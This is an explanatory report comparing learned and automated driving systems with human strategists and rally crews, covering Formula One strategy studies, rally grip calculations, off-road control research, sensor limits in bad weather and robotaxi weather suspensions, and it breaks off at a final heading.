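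In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of imitating human decisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained a program in the Mercedes team's race simulator. They compared it with Mercedes's existing strategy model and with a baseline that picked at random from strategies published on the Formula One website. The table shows average finishing positions, where lower is better.

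| Strategy | Bahrain 2023 | Average of 14 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on Bahrain only | 5.33 | not tested |
| Learned on nine tracks | 6.45 | 5.88 |
| Mercedes's model | 5.86 | 5.39 |
| Published strategies | 5.63 | 6.31 |

The specialised program's win at Bahrain is less impressive because Mercedes's model did worse there than random published strategies. Across all 14 tracks, Mercedes's model was the best of those tested. A version trained only on the Japanese track typically made three stops within five laps at Abu Dhabi and finished 8.5 places behind Mercedes's model.

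The reward also affected how much risk the program took. At the end of a race, the program received 100 times the championship points for its finishing position, which are 25 for first, 18 for second and 12 for fourth. An even chance of first or fourth is worth 18.5 points on average, so the program should choose it over a certain second place, even when a team would need only second place to win the championship and should take the safer option. The program received the same final reward for 11th place as for last.

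*Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2025) compared a program that had learned race strategy with an exactly calculated optimum. In a 1.5-hour race without rivals or accidents, the program finished about 5 seconds, or roughly 0.1%, behind the optimum. Méndez and Thraves included rivals and accidents, and trained programs with five reinforcement-learning methods. Only two of the five beat a conventional optimiser both in fully simulated races and in replays of eight real races from 2024. In the replays, the best program finished an average of 0.66 places ahead of the strategies the drivers had actually used.

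This is the best evidence yet that a program can match Formula One's strategists. But the researchers had to simulate the real strategies too, and a simulator leaves out much of what a team knows during a race.

### Who makes the call, and on what evidence?

Before a race, Formula One teams choose candidate strategies and test them in millions of simulated races, according to Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Mercedes. They wrote in early 2025 that the industry was not yet using a program trained in simulation to choose strategy during a race.

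People apparently still made the final decisions in 2026. Méndez and Thraves describe strategists deciding on each lap whether to pit, and designed their program to support those decisions. For each option, it simulates the rest of the race and shows the range of likely results, so a strategist can weigh the average result against the risk of a very bad finish. When they applied it to the 2024 races, the team's decision was better on some laps, the program's recommendation was better on others, and sometimes a third option would have beaten both. King's College London's *AI driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* also presents the Mercedes work as decision support. But teams guard their software closely, so their current practice may be ahead of the published research.

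The fact that a person makes the final call does not prove that people are better at race strategy, and that person can miss a computer's mistakes. Heilmeier and colleagues cite a study of the last race of 2010, in which Ferrari's decision-support system led the team to the wrong conclusions about strategy. A stronger reason to keep people involved is that they may have information the software lacks, much of it from the driver.

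Werner, Oberhuber and Betz (2024), in *Accelerating Autonomy*, interviewed 11 racing drivers, instructors and vehicle specialists about how drivers find a car's limit. Drivers listen for changes in the squeal of the tyres, feel the car's rotation through the seat, and notice when the steering goes light, which means the front tyres are losing grip. Above all, they compare what the car does with what they expected. Skilled drivers can also judge the wear on each tyre. If the car turns too little in left-hand corners, for instance, the right front tyre may be worn. This information helps in choosing when to pit, so the person or program planning the race depends on whoever is driving.

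Drivers' accounts of their own skill may not be accurate, and the interviews were mostly about grip, not overtaking. A machine may also be able to get this information, since several interviewees thought that a motion sensor or a learned model could replace the feeling in the seat. Betz's group has since built a system, APEX, that imitates how drivers search for the limit. In tests with Mercedes-AMG, it beat a former touring-car racer by a second but was about 1.5 seconds a lap slower than the Formula One driver George Russell, according to Leiphone.

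In the rain, the drivers use their first lap as a test, starting with 30–50% less steering, braking and acceleration. They then search for grip again and change their line as the track changes. How much risk they accept depends on the session and the team's wider strategy. Heilmeier and colleagues left wet races out of their training data because the decision to change tyres in those races depends mainly on what the driver reports and how damp the track is. Méndez and Thraves also excluded races with many laps on wet-weather tyres. The success of their programs is therefore not evidence of how well a computer would decide the pit stops that depend most on a driver's judgement.

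## What does rally driving demand that circuit racing does not?

Rally crews routinely deal with the changing grip that makes wet races hard to plan. They have to drive a road at full speed after practising on it only slowly, and the surface may have changed since.

### Stages and pace notes

A rally is a series of timed runs, called special stages, on ordinary roads closed to traffic. The cars start one at a time, minutes apart, and the crew with the lowest total time wins. Each crew has a driver and a co-driver.

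Before the event, crews carry out a reconnaissance of the route. According to *WRC explained*, Keith's guide to the World Rally Championship, this usually takes two days and crews must keep to a speed limit. A circuit racer might do 200 laps in a weekend, whereas a rally driver may see a stage once a year. The sport's governing body, the FIA, also restricts extra practice. Under its 2026 rules, nobody connected with an entered crew may travel on a stage's route without permission once the organisers have published the itinerary.

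The crew uses the reconnaissance to write its pace notes. A note might be "100, left 4 over crest, tightens 3, don't cut". In a system where lower numbers mean tighter bends, this describes 100 metres of straight road, then a medium left-hand bend over a crest. The bend gets tighter, and a hazard on the inside makes cutting the corner unwise. The co-driver reads each note aloud just before the driver needs it, so the driver can set the car up for a bend that neither can see yet.

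Rally roads vary a great deal. The FIA planned 14 championship rounds for 2026, nine on gravel, four on asphalt and one on ice and snow, although the organisers cancelled the final round, in Saudi Arabia (Gruhler, 2026, *Neue Rallye-Ära*). A single road also changes during the day. On gravel, each car throws loose stones off the driving line, and later cars may dig ruts. The top drivers start at least three minutes apart on gravel and two on asphalt, according to *Rule changes for 2026*. The tenth car on a gravel stage therefore starts at least 27 minutes after the first, on a road the earlier cars have altered.

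### What a wrong guess about grip costs

On a flat corner, the highest speed a car can hold depends on two things, the radius of the bend and the grip:

v = √(μgr)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and r is the radius in metres. The grip, μ, is the largest sideways force the tyres can produce, as a fraction of the car's weight. For a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the formula gives these limits:

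| Grip (μ) | Roughly the surface | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | dry asphalt | 76 km/h |
| 0.5 | gravel | 56 km/h |
| 0.2 | ice or packed snow | 36 km/h |

The maximum speed through a bend rises with the square root of the grip, so a 20% error in the grip causes an error of about 10% in the speed, which can still be enough to put a car off the road. Suppose a driver expects a grip of 0.5 and enters a bend with a 50-metre radius at 56 km/h, but the grip is 0.4. The tightest curve the car can follow at that speed has a radius of 62.5 metres. After 30 metres, or about two seconds, the car is about 1.7 metres wide of its line, which is a lot on a narrow forest road.

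A patch of ice is much worse. A driver who expects dry asphalt arrives at the bend at 76 km/h, but on ice the car needs to be doing 36 km/h. On dry asphalt, with a grip of 0.9, the car could slow down that much in about 19 metres. On ice it needs 87 metres, so if the ice starts well before the bend, the crew has to know about it almost 90 metres in advance.

Underestimating the grip does less harm than overestimating it. If the grip is 0.5 and the driver assumes 0.4, the car takes a right-angled bend of this radius about 0.6 seconds more slowly than it could. A crash usually loses far more time. Keith says that a crew whose car the mechanics can repair may restart the next morning with a ten-minute penalty. The driver would have to be this cautious in about a thousand bends to lose as much time. But being this cautious in only 100 bends would lose a minute, which could easily be enough to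 lose the rally. The crew therefore has to estimate the grip well and can't leave a large margin everywhere.

Even with instruments, estimates of grip are quite uncertain. In *Demonstrating HOUND*, Talia, Schmittle and colleagues (2023) used motion measurements from a small driverless car to estimate the grip of flat outdoor tiles at 0.65, give or take 0.1. For the 50-metre bend, that range gives a maximum speed of anywhere from 59 to 69 km/h. Grip is harder to measure on a gravel road that other cars are churning up.

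### Tyres, road position and a lead

A rally crew chooses tyres under uncertainty and has to keep to that choice for longer than a circuit team does. Mechanics can work on the car only at a central service park, for 15 minutes in the morning, 30 at midday and 45 in the evening. Between visits, the crew drives a loop of several stages with only the tyres on the car and any spares it carries.

Suppose a loop has 40 kilometres of stages, and 10 of them cross a mountain where it may rain. Hard tyres are the better choice in the dry, but lose 2 seconds a kilometre in the wet. Soft tyres are better in the wet, but lose half a second a kilometre in the dry. With these invented numbers, the time each choice loses over the loop is:

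| | Rain on the mountain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tyres | 20 s | 0 s |
| Soft tyres | 15 s | 20 s |

Soft tyres are better on average only if the chance of rain is above 80%. A crew that is 15 seconds behind might still choose them at a lower probability, because it will probably stay behind if it picks the same tyres as the leader. For the same reason, the leader may prefer to copy the nearest rival's choice.

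Running order matters most on gravel. The first car clears loose stones from the road, which drivers call sweeping, and leaves a cleaner line for the cars behind. If sweeping raises the grip coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55, the maximum cornering speed rises by about 5%. On asphalt, the earlier cars can have the advantage, because cars that cut corners drag mud onto the road. The sporting regulations of the FIA (2024) based Friday's starting order for the second group of priority drivers on the current championship standings, so a driver who did well in one rally could get a worse place on the road in the next. Accounting for this requires planning over a whole season.

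A crew with a lead has to decide where to give up time. If its rivals don't speed up, a crew that is 40 seconds ahead with 80 kilometres of stages left can lose half a second per kilometre before the lead is gone. At an average of 100 km/h, that means driving about 1.4% slower, which reduces the grip the car needs in each corner by less than 3%. Slowing evenly therefore adds hardly any safety, and the crew gains more by slowing down for the most doubtful corners. Taking the 50-metre gravel bend 10% below the limit loses a little over half a second, not counting the time lost on the straights around it, and reduces the grip needed by 19%. A 40-second lead would cover about 70 such bends.

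This calculation assumes that the crew's priority is winning the rally, but it may be the championship. With one day left in Sardinia in October 2026, Elfyn Evans led Oliver Solberg by only six points in the championship (Motorline.cc, *WRC Italien*, 2026). Thierry Neuville had just retired from second place. Sunday's stages offered up to ten bonus points, so Evans could have lost his lead by driving very slowly, but a crash might have lost him more points than the bonuses were worth. Solberg won the rally and Evans became champion (Gruhler, *Sebastien Loeb und Teemu Suninen testen für Project Rally One*, 2026). We can't tell from the result how much risk Evans chose to take.

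A computer could handle all these choices much as it handles pit stops, by simulating the rest of the event many times. The hard part is getting good estimates of the weather, the grip and the chance of a crash, which depend on what is happening to the road.

### How AutoRally chooses its steering

Most research on driverless cars at the handling limit on dirt uses small vehicles. The best-known is AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale electric truck that researchers at Georgia Tech built, which is about a metre long and weighs 22 kilograms. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) explains that developing and testing a full-size vehicle can cost up to $1 million, and that no company is willing to run tests that are very likely to cause damage or injury.

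Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, describe how the truck drives. Dividing the work between a planner and a separate controller, as the Munich team did on the circuit, can go wrong on dirt, because a planner with a crude idea of how the car slides may choose a path that the car can't follow, or reject a bold one that it could. AutoRally's software plans and controls in a single step:

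1. It starts with the plan left over from the previous round, a sequence of steering and throttle commands for the next two seconds.
2. It makes many variations on this plan by adding random changes to the commands.
3. It simulates where each sequence would take the truck and adds up a cost for it.
4. It averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with a low cost, and smooths the result.
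5. It sends only the first command to the truck, then repeats the process from the truck's new position.

The software simulates 1,200 sequences of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second. That would require about 4.8 million small predictions every second, so it runs the simulations in parallel on a graphics processor.

The weight of sequence k is

w(k) = exp(−(S(k) − ρ) / λ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all sequences)

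- **S(k)** is the cost of the sequence.
- **ρ** is the lowest cost of any sequence in the round. Subtracting it keeps the numbers in a range that the computer can handle and does not affect the weights.
- **λ** sets how strict the selection is. If it is close to zero, the best sequence gets nearly all the weight, and if it is very large, the software takes almost a plain average.

Williams and colleagues set λ to 12.5. Suppose three sequences have costs of 100, 110 and 150, and begin by steering 10, 14 and 2 degrees to the left. The exponential terms are 1, 0.45 and 0.02, which give weights of about 68%, 31% and 1%, so the truck steers 11 degrees to the left. The third sequence has almost no influence, though its cost is only 50% higher than the best one's.

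The software penalises simulated sequences for straying towards the edge of the track, missing a target speed and sliding sideways. The penalty for leaving the track is 10,000 if it happens at once, and shrinks by a tenth with each later step, to about 2 at the end of the two seconds. The researchers needed the penalty to shrink because a bump could push the truck to a point from which nearly every simulated sequence left the track. With a fixed penalty, the software would have rejected almost all of them and had little left to choose from.

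The simulation used a small neural network, which the researchers trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The driver went round the track slowly and quickly, zigzagged, braked hard and slid the truck on purpose. The network learned how the truck responds to the controls, and the software worked out for itself how to get round the track.

The truck then drove more than 1,700 laps of a roughly oval dirt track, 30 metres across at its widest, with several versions of the software. The results for the best version were:

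| Target speed | Successful laps, anticlockwise | Successful laps, clockwise | Average lap times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 100% | 100% | 17.0 s and 16.0 s |
| 8.5 m/s | 100% | 100% | 11.8 s and 12.2 s |
| 11 m/s | 100% | 76% | 9.3 s and 10.1 s |

The highest target speed was well beyond what the track allowed, and the truck never exceeded about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). An older kind of model, based on equations of vehicle physics, completed fewer than half its laps at that setting. The learned model therefore made a large difference, which is good evidence that a computer can control a sliding vehicle on dirt.

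The truck experiment is weaker evidence about rallying. The researchers had surveyed the edges of the track by satellite, and the truck repeatedly drove the same short loop. They counted only failures of the controller and classed laps as invalid when the truck failed because it lost the satellite signal, which was much more common. The network had no information about the condition of the track, which the researchers give as one reason for its large prediction errors.

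The truck also planned only two seconds ahead. Its decisions were tactical in the driving sense, and the engineers largely decided how much risk it would take when they set the target speed.

### Bumps and changing ground

The corner formula assumes a smooth road. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) points out that on rough ground a vehicle can roll over by taking a turn too fast on a surface with good grip or by driving a wheel into a bank of earth. Slowing down doesn't always help, since a vehicle may need speed at the bottom of a steep, loose hill to reach the top.

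In *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended AutoRally's method to uneven ground. Like AutoRally, their software samples and weights many sequences of control inputs, but its prediction model also uses a height map of the ground around the car to predict how the car will pitch, roll and land. They added penalties for sequences that would tilt the car too far, make it hit the ground too hard or take it into situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. They measured this uncertainty partly by how much the predictions of five trained versions of the model differed.

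The researchers tested the software in a detailed simulator, on ten laps of a bumpy track. They defined a failure as the car leaving the track or badly losing stability. After each failure, they put the car back and let it continue.

| Model and penalties | Target speed | Average lap | Failures in ten laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-ground model | 30 km/h | 127.6 s | 5 |
| Flat-ground model | 40 km/h | 116.6 s | 19 |
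| Height-map model, no new penalties | 40 km/h | 117.5 s | 17 |
| With tilt penalty | 40 km/h | 120.9 s | 23 |
| With tilt and impact penalties | 40 km/h | 136.3 s | 3 |
| With all three penalties | 40 km/h | 134.7 s | 0 |

The better model hardly helped until the cost function used its predictions. The full version was the only one without failures, but it took about 16% longer per lap than the flat-ground model at the same target speed. This would still be a good trade in a rally, where rolling the car once might put a crew out of the event. The full version could also speed up when that was safer. At a crack in the ground, it predicted that the car would lose stability if it crossed slowly, so it accelerated a little and got across, while the flat-ground version stopped.

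Lee and colleagues assumed that the vehicle had a complete map of the terrain. A rally stage changes too quickly for this to be safe, so a car also needs to detect changes as it drives. Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains*, using another one-fifth-scale truck. Their software also samples and weights many sequences, but first it summarises the last five seconds of driving by comparing the control commands with how the truck moved. It then uses this summary to simulate every candidate sequence, so nobody has to label the surface as grass or gravel.

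The researchers had the truck follow a figure of eight on several surfaces and measured its average distance from the intended path. At 2 metres per second, it stayed within a few centimetres on every surface. At 6 metres per second, the tyres slid much more and the surface made a big difference. A specialist version, trained on 30 minutes of driving on a paved road, was 9 centimetres off on the road but 115 on a wet grass slope. The adaptive version, trained on simulated data and only about five minutes of real driving on each of four surfaces, was 11 centimetres off on the road and 63 on the wet grass.

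The adaptive software therefore lost very little accuracy on the familiar surface and was much more accurate on the unfamiliar one. An average error of 63 centimetres is still large for a truck of this size at 22 km/h. Learning from recent motion also has a more basic limit, because the software can't detect a new surface until the truck is on it. At 100 km/h a rally car covers almost 140 metres in five seconds, so it could be in the middle of an icy bend before the summary contained much information about the ice. A crew can prepare earlier if its notes mention the ice or the driver notices that the road ahead looks different.

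Speed is also a problem for the sensors. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes the truck that Rana and colleagues used, reports that the truck's software limits it to about 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Above that speed, motion smears the sensor readings, and the sensors don't reach far enough ahead for the truck to react in time.

### Sliding on purpose

On loose surfaces, rally drivers often slide the car deliberately. They turn it before the bend, let the rear swing out, then control the angle with the throttle and opposite steering. AutoRally's controller limited such slides by rejecting any sequence of controls in which the truck slid at more than about 43 degrees to its direction of travel, because large angles tended to end in a spin.

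Other researchers have made sliding the aim. Stanford University (2024) and the Toyota Research Institute announced the first fully autonomous tandem drift, in which two driverless cars slid through manoeuvres together. Software in the leading car planned and carried out its own line. The second car had to follow closely and copy each movement, so it needed to control its own slide while reacting to the leading car's.

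This impressive car control makes it hard to argue that software can't handle a car once the tyres have lost grip. But a drifting car slides where its driver or software intends, while a rally driver also has to deal with unexpected slides when the grip is lower than the notes suggested. Drifting is also a judged sport, so even a perfect routine would not show how quickly the car could cover a rally stage.

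### Full-size cars on rally roads

The most direct test on a real stage road took place in Estonia in 2023, when 27 students at the University of Tartu trained neural networks to steer a car, using about 500 kilometres of recordings from the stages of Rally Estonia. The organisers chose these roads because they were designed to be difficult for people. The University of Tartu's *Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results* describes two rounds. The first was a simulation based on the recordings, in which even the best entry crashed 167 times, counting as a crash any time the car strayed more than a metre from the recorded path.

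The five best teams then tried their networks in a real car on a 4.5-kilometre section of the rally's Elva stage. Each network drove the section in both directions, a total of 9 kilometres, with a safety driver who took over when it seemed necessary. The winning network needed one intervention, three others needed three each, and the fifth needed four. The organisers concluded that following the road was too simple a task, because the teams needed so few interventions and their results were so close.

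That is a fair conclusion about following a road at a safe speed, but it has little bearing on driving a rally stage. The competition ranked teams by number of interventions, with smooth steering as the tie-breaker, and ignored time, so a network could do well without ever approaching the limit of grip. One intervention in 9 kilometres would also be serious at rally speed, where a car that leaves its line may hit a tree before anyone can correct it.

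A self-driving Maserati also took part in the 2025 Carrera Panamericana, a classic road rally across Mexico. Politecnico di Milano's *Autonomous Driving at the 2025 Carrera Panamericana* reports that the car, running the university's software, drove 440 kilometres by itself through city traffic, rain and mountain passes. A professional driver, Luis Díaz, sat ready to take over.

The distance is good evidence that the system could cope with varied roads, but not that it could drive at rally pace. Irais (2025), writing during the event, reported that the car was limited to 60 km/h for safety reasons, and that it followed a lead car and copied its path. The project's organisers planned to use self-driving mode mainly on the way into and out of cities. Courthouse News explains that the Carrera has timed speed stages on closed roads, with untimed transit stages between them in ordinary traffic.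 The Maserati seems to have driven itself mostly in the transit stages.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked on a different problem in its RACER programme, in which full-size driverless vehicles cross open country. They have to find a route where there may be no road, whereas a rally crew has to drive a given road as fast as the surface permits, so success at one task doesn't establish success at the other.

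No driverless car appears to have been timed against a professional rally crew on the same stage, although a small private test could have gone unreported. The nearest thing to a comparison was an informal one at the Goodwood Festival of Speed in England, where a journalist from TechRadar (2018) rode with rally driver Mads Østberg on a forest stage, then in a self-driving 1965 Ford Mustang on the festival's 1.86-kilometre hill climb. The Mustang was slow and had brushed a hay bale earlier in the event. The journalist thought the forest course was too unpredictable for any programmed car.

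The journalist's view was only an impression, because the two cars drove different courses and nobody compared their times. One of the reasons given also supports the opposite conclusion. Østberg had driven the stage so often that he knew every stone on it, and computers are good at remembering where things are.

### An exact map against a crew that adapts

A computer has advantages in the part of rallying that depends on memory. Pace notes compress a bend into a few words, while a car with lidar could record the bend's shape to within centimetres in a single slow pass. Software would not mishear "left 3" as "left 5" or lose its place in the notes. If a co-driver reads a note one second late at 100 km/h, the driver hears it 28 metres further down the road.

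The map is useful only if the software can locate the car on it. In AutoRally's tests, satellite signal problems spoiled more laps than controller failures did, even on an open track with a base station nearby. Forests and mountains block these signals. A car can instead match its lidar scans to a map, as the Munich team's car did in Abu Dhabi, but a forest road has fewer permanent features than a circuit and may look different after a day of rallying. A human crew that loses its place can find it again by recognising a bend.

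Even with a perfect map of the road's shape, a rally driver still has to judge the grip. Grip and radius have the same effect on the limit in the corner formula, so misjudging the grip by 20% is as bad as misjudging the radius by 20%. The road's shape hardly changes between reconnaissance and the rally, but its grip can change between one car and the next. A stored grip map, like the one the Munich team used, would go out of date fastest on the roads where the car needed it most.

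The argument for a human crew is that people adjust quickly. Bergerhoff and colleagues' driver learned an unfamiliar circuit in about three laps, much faster than the software did. A rally crew gets fewer than three attempts at full speed before its time counts. It has to apply what it learned on the last few bends, and on other roads in other years, to a bend it is about to see. Rana and colleagues showed that software can do some of this too, but they did not compare it with a human driver, and their truck moved at about a fifth of a rally car's speed.

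People probably still have a large advantage in rally driving, since full-size driverless cars have been so slow on rally roads. It is harder to say how much of that advantage comes from judgement, because far more money and effort has gone into driverless circuit racing, and engineers have good reason to be cautious on a road lined with trees. A fair test would give a crew and a computer the same car, the same limited reconnaissance and one timed run each, preferably late in the running order, after other cars had changed the road.

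A computer might be useful in a rally car well before it could win such a test. In a rally crew, the co-driver keeps track of the road ahead and the driver decides how fast to take each bend. The co-driver's memory and timing are easier to automate than the driver's decisions. If a team automated them, a machine would supply the plan and a person would carry it out, which is the reverse of what the delegation claim recommends.

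## Can sensors see enough in dust, snow, rain and glare?

A driverless rally car would need sensors that work in another car's dust, in low sun and in falling snow, and no single sensor works in all three. A good combination can usually detect enough for slow driving, but poor visibility still limits how fast any car can safely go. Measuring a surface's grip before the tyres reach it also remains hard.

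### How each sensor works and fails

A camera records brightness and colour, which software can use to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from an object's apparent size, its movement between frames or the difference between two cameras' views. Low sun can turn part of the image white and hide a car in that direction. In the dark, a camera collects so little light that the picture is grainy unless it uses a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves.

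Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness is no problem. It times how long each laser pulse takes to come back:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has travelled 120 metres, so the object is 60 metres away. Fog, dust and snow scatter some of the light, which weakens the echo, and reflect some of it straight back, which can look like an object close to the car. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists both effects, along with sparser measured points, as reasons why lidar detects objects much less well in bad weather.

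Fog weakens light exponentially. If the visibility is V metres, the share of light that gets through d metres of fog is roughly

e^(−3d/V)

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, about 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches a camera directly. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so its echo falls to about 5% of its normal strength. Cameras aren't necessarily better than lidar in fog, though, because the car has to stand out against a bright grey background for a camera to detect it, while lidar needs only a faint echo.

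Radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. It also measures directly how fast an object is approaching, but its picture is coarse. A simple radar can resolve an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For a 10-centimetre antenna, that is about 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. Such a radar may detect a stopped vehicle without showing which lane it is in. Some software also ignores echoes from stationary objects, to avoid braking for bridges and signs, and can then miss a stopped car.

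Satellite positioning can fail in forests, in tunnels and among tall buildings. Motion sensors work in any weather and can bridge the gap by adding up the car's movements, but their errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration makes the estimated position wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

Vibration makes this worse. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the engine and stiff chassis of the Munich racing car shook its motion sensors so much that the team had to measure at a high rate and design special filters. Otherwise, rapid shaking can show up in the data as a slow movement that never happened.

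Any outward-facing sensor can also get covered. A splash of mud on a camera may block its view of a whole car, and a layer of ice or wet snow can weaken even a radar signal. Wipers, heaters and jets of air or water help, provided the car detects that a sensor is covered.

### When several sensors are better than one

One sensor can make up for another's weaknesses. The Munich car carried seven cameras, but its software for detecting other cars relied on lidar and radar. The software first removed lidar points that lay off the track or looked like dust, reflections or sensor faults, which helped cut each scan from about 200,000 points to 4,000. Radar data was too sparse for such heavy filtering, but it covered areas the lidar couldn't, such as the blind spot behind the rear wing. A filter strict enough to remove all the dust may also remove a faint echo from a real car.

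A second sensor helps less when the same weather impairs both. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 2% of obstacles in clear weather and 50% in heavy snow, and that it snows heavily 5% of the time. Each then misses 4.4% overall. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, both miss the same obstacle about 1.3% of the time, almost always in snow. That is nearly seven times the 0.19% found by multiplying their overall miss rates, which ignores the effect of snow on both.

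Radar is valuable because it does not depend on light. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found negligible effects of fog and rain on radar, but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. The researchers had no validated model of how weather degrades radar, so the simulated weather in their own test degraded only the cameras and lidar. That was reasonable, but it means the test assumes radar's resilience and cannot provide new evidence for it.

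*RAF* (2026) measured how well different combinations of sensors detected objects in bad weather. It scored them by average precision, which rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections, with 100 as a perfect score. A system called CRN scored 41.5 with cameras and radar, and 66.4 with lidar as well. Lidar therefore remains very useful in bad weather, even though the weather degrades it. These scores compare sets of sensors in the same conditions, so they don't show how much the weather reduced detection.

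Adding cameras to lidar and radar gave a less consistent result. The cameras always improved detection in normal weather, but in bad weather they sometimes made it worse, because the software treated parts of a spoiled image as information. This gives some support to the argument that extra sensors can confuse a car. The researchers kept the cameras and had the software judge how reliable each sensor was and rely less on the bad ones, which made it less vulnerable to spoiled images.

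### How fast can a car go if it can see only 30 metres?

A car is driving within its sight if it can stop before reaching anything that comes into view. Its stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2μg)

Here t is the delay before braking starts, and v, μ and g are the speed, grip and gravity from the cornering formula. At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with a grip of 0.4 and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 8 metres before it brakes and 98 metres while braking, or about 107 metres in all.

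For a given sight distance d, the highest safe speed is

v = √((μgt)² + 2μgd) − μgt

If dust cuts sight to 30 metres, this gives a safe speed of 14.2 metres per second, or about 51 km/h. The table shows the safe speed for other distances and levels of grip, assuming the same delay.

| Sight distance | Grip 0.9 (dry asphalt) | Grip 0.4 (loose gravel) | Grip 0.2 (ice or packed snow) |
|---|---|---|---|
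| 30 m | 74 km/h | 51 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 60 m | 108 km/h | 74 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 100 m | 142 km/h | 97 km/h | 69 km/h |

Quick reactions help little when visibility is poor. On gravel with 30 metres of sight, a person who takes 0.65 seconds to react could safely drive at 47 km/h, and the computer at 51 km/h. A computer with no delay could manage 55 km/h. Doubling the sight distance adds 23 km/h, so a sensor that works through dust would help far more than a faster processor.

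The Munich car could see more than far enough to stop on a clear, dry circuit. At 70 metres per second, with braking of 20 m/s² and the same delay, it would need about 144 metres to stop, well within its 200-metre tracking range. If rain halved its braking, it would need 266 metres, so it would have to slow down even if the rain did not affect its sensors.

A map or pace notes let a driver go faster than sight alone allows. Suppose a rally car enters a 200-metre gravel straight at 100 km/h, in dust that limits sight to 30 metres, and the bend at the end can be taken at no more than 50 km/h. A crew that knows nothing about the road should drive the whole straight at 51 km/h, which takes about 14 seconds. A crew with accurate notes can hold 100 km/h for about 127 metres and then brake for the bend, which takes about 8 seconds in total.

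Pace notes don't show anything that has changed since the crew wrote them, such as a stopped car, a rock on the driving line or a new patch of mud. A crew driving at 100 km/h that first saw a stopped car 30 metres ahead would still be doing about 88 km/h when it hit the car. Closed roads and staggered starts make this less likely on a rally, and the gaps between cars also give the dust time to settle. A car using a map of a public road has no such protection, because the traffic is always changing.

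Driving faster than sight allows therefore means deciding without knowing whether the road ahead is clear. If there were a 1 in 5,000 chance of a stopped car on that straight, and a crash added only the ten-minute penalty for restarting, the risk would add 0.12 seconds on average, while the extra speed would save 6 seconds. A program told to minimise total time would take that risk every time. The calculation leaves out the chance of killing someone, and deciding how much weight to give that is part of choosing the program's aim.

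### Measuring grip before the tyres reach it

All these speeds hold only if the driver knows the grip, but software like the adaptive off-road truck's can detect a new surface only once the tyres are on it.

Engineers have three main ways to get an earlier warning. A camera can classify the road ahead as dry, wet or snowy from its colour, texture and shine. An infrared sensor can shine light on the road and compare how much comes back at different wavelengths, because water and ice absorb them differently. Cars can also share measurements, so one that slips on a bridge can warn those behind it.

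None of these methods measures grip itself. The same snow gives a studded tyre more grip than an ordinary one, and a thin layer of gravel can hide a hard surface or a soft one. Distance also makes ice harder to see. A rally crew needs roughly 90 metres' warning of ice before a bend. At that distance, a sensor mounted 1.5 metres above the road views the surface at less than one degree, so a metre-long patch of ice looks less than 2 centimetres tall. Measurements shared by cars ahead avoid this problem, but the first car on a frozen road has none to use.

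Context can make a doubtful warning much more useful. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of icy bends and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. If only 1% of bends are icy, an alarm means a 15% chance of ice. If 20% of shaded bends are icy after a freezing night, the same alarm at one of them means an 82% chance. An experienced driver makes this sort of adjustment without doing the sum, and a computer with a thermometer, a weather forecast and a map of shaded roads could make it too.

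### Where driverless taxis stop for the weather

A driverless taxi can drive slowly or refuse a trip, so it doesn't need to solve the rally driver's problem. The largest American service, Waymo, uses cameras, lidar and radar. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

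Snow is the least proven condition. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said that the company's system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that its ability to drive in snowier weather was still being developed. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) reports that Waymo started testing cars without a driver there in October 2026. Tesla, whose cars use only cameras, also plans to bring driverless taxis to the Detroit area. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) describes the coming winter as one of the industry's toughest tests. The winter should also allow a useful comparison of the two companies' sensors, although their software, routes and rules for suspending service will differ as well.

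Flooding has already stopped Waymo's robotaxi service several times. On 18 November 2026, the company suspended rides in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere in the city.

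Five days later, Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area before the next storm. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and public safety advice. City officials were also asking people to avoid nonessential travel, so the suspension doesn't by itself show that the cars would have done worse than human drivers.

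### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

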